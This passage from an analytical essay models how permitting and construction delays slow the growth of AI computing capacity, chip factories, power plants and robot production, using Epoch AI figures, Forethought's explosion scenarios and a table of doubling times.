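A delay that happens once slows growth much less than one that applies to every project. At *a* = 1, capacity grows a thousandfold in 6.9 years without any delay. This would take 8.9 years if developers had to wait two years before starting but faced no further delay, and 16.2 years if every project were delayed by two years. TSMC's work on 18,000 rules in Arizona was mostly a one-off delay, as is getting the first reactor of a new design approved. Requiring a separate air permit for every new factory causes a repeated delay. Approving a whole industrial zone or a standard design in advance could turn much of a repeated delay into a single one.

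The equation assumes that developers start projects in proportion to the capacity they already have. In practice, they can start earlier if they expect demand to grow and can find the money, workers and equipment. Developers who foresee the explosion can therefore make up for some of the delay.

### How fast computing capacity is growing

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth appears to have slowed further in the latest figures, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

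Other measures show similar or faster growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second figure comes from an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI had earlier estimated, using data up to January 2026, that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

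AI computing capacity is growing so fast that a delay of a few months between the sale of chips and their use leaves a large share of it idle. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s would have been in use if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six.

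At 2.6-fold growth a year, capacity doubles in a little under nine months. That is almost as fast as the no-delay case with *a* = 1, even though chip factories take years to build. With a four-year delay, the equation gives this growth rate only if *a* is about 44, which means each unit of AI capacity four years ago would have had to start 44 new units a year.

AI capacity did not do that by itself. Investors brought in money from outside the industry, chipmakers used factories they already had, and many data centres drew on existing power plants. Better chip designs also raised the computing power of each wafer. According to Epoch AI, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025, rather than the processors themselves. This suggests AI companies could still get processors from existing factories.

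This is the best evidence that long delays are compatible with very fast growth, at least while AI can draw on a much larger economy. It also makes Burtsev's example look pessimistic, because at 2.6-fold growth a year, the 50-fold expansion in that example would take 4.1 years instead of 15.6.

But five more years of such growth would multiply capacity by almost 120. As AI takes up more of the world's chip factories and power plants, less will be left to divert, and growth will depend more on new construction. The delays in the equation should then matter more.

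The recent growth figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a complete halt to new data centres would delay a software explosion. The review's 17-month calculation holds computing power fixed. If computing power instead grew 2.6-fold a year, and each new chip simply ran more AI researchers, reaching the same point would take about ten months in the same model. A halt would therefore add about seven months if labour can replace computing power in research. If it cannot, a halt could prevent the software explosion altogether.

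### The industrial explosion

Forethought's researchers have also studied an "industrial explosion", in which AI speeds up physical production as much as research. They expect it to start later and go more slowly than an intelligence explosion, because physical work is harder to automate and building robots takes longer than copying software.

In the account's first stage, AI tells human workers what to do. Better workers might double output, better-run companies might triple it, and people moving from office jobs to physical work might double it again. Together, these changes would raise output roughly tenfold.

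In the next stage, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. Forethought's researchers tentatively estimate that these would at first double in number about once a year. American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their plant and equipment, so putting all of that output into more plant and equipment would double the stock in roughly two years. The researchers think AI management could shorten this, perhaps to one year. As a check, they estimate how long a humanoid robot would have to work to pay for its own construction, and again get about a year.

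Growth would then accelerate. Past cost declines in other industries suggest that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Eventually the doubling time might fall to days or weeks. The evidence for that comes mostly from biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

These estimates explicitly leave out human bottlenecks. In the delay equation, a one-year doubling time without delay corresponds to *a* = 0.69. If every project then took two years to permit and build, the doubling time would be exactly two years. If robots improved until they could double every month without delay, the same two-year wait would limit them to one doubling every eight months, or three doublings in two years instead of 24.

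The real effect would probably be smaller, because robots don't need a new permit for each robot they make. They could first fill existing factories, work around the clock and replace old equipment. Permitting delays apply mainly to new sites, power plants and mines. Once the existing sites were full, though, whichever of these took longest to approve could hold back the rest.

### When permits matter in each loop

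Permits do not hold back the software loop at the start, and they may never do so. They would start to matter late, after companies had filled the data centres they were already building, if research turned out to need much more computing power or if software reached its limits early. At the low end of Forethought's range, software would reach its limits after a millionfold improvement.

In the chip technology loop, permits also matter late, when a new process needs another factory or changes the emissions of an existing one. Tests matter from the beginning because every new chip has to pass them. Large gains are possible without construction. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%, because newer models were more powerful.

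Permits matter early in the chip production loop because every new factory and power plant needs permission before it can add capacity. Once the projects that already have permits are finished, the delay equation roughly estimates how much faster the loop would run without the wait for permits. The table uses *a* = 1 and treats each kind of project as if it alone determined the loop's speed. The waits for chip factories come from Exyte, and those for power plants are the five-year median and its rough breakdown, both used earlier.

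| Project | Wait per project | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| American power plant | 60 months | 2.61 years |
| The same, with instant documents, studies, queue and consent | 30 months | 1.81 years |
| American chip factory | 38 months | 2.04 years |
| The same, with instant permits and design | 24 months | 1.63 years |
| Taiwanese chip factory | 19 months | 1.47 years |
| The same, with instant permits and design | 13 months | 1.26 years |

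Instant permits and designs would shorten the doubling time by about a fifth for American chip factories and by about a seventh for Taiwanese ones. At *a* = 10, the American reduction would rise to more than a quarter. Building in Taiwan instead of the United States would shorten the doubling time more than abolishing every American permit. For power plants, the reduction is almost a third, but that includes removing the queue and the engineering studies as well as the permits.
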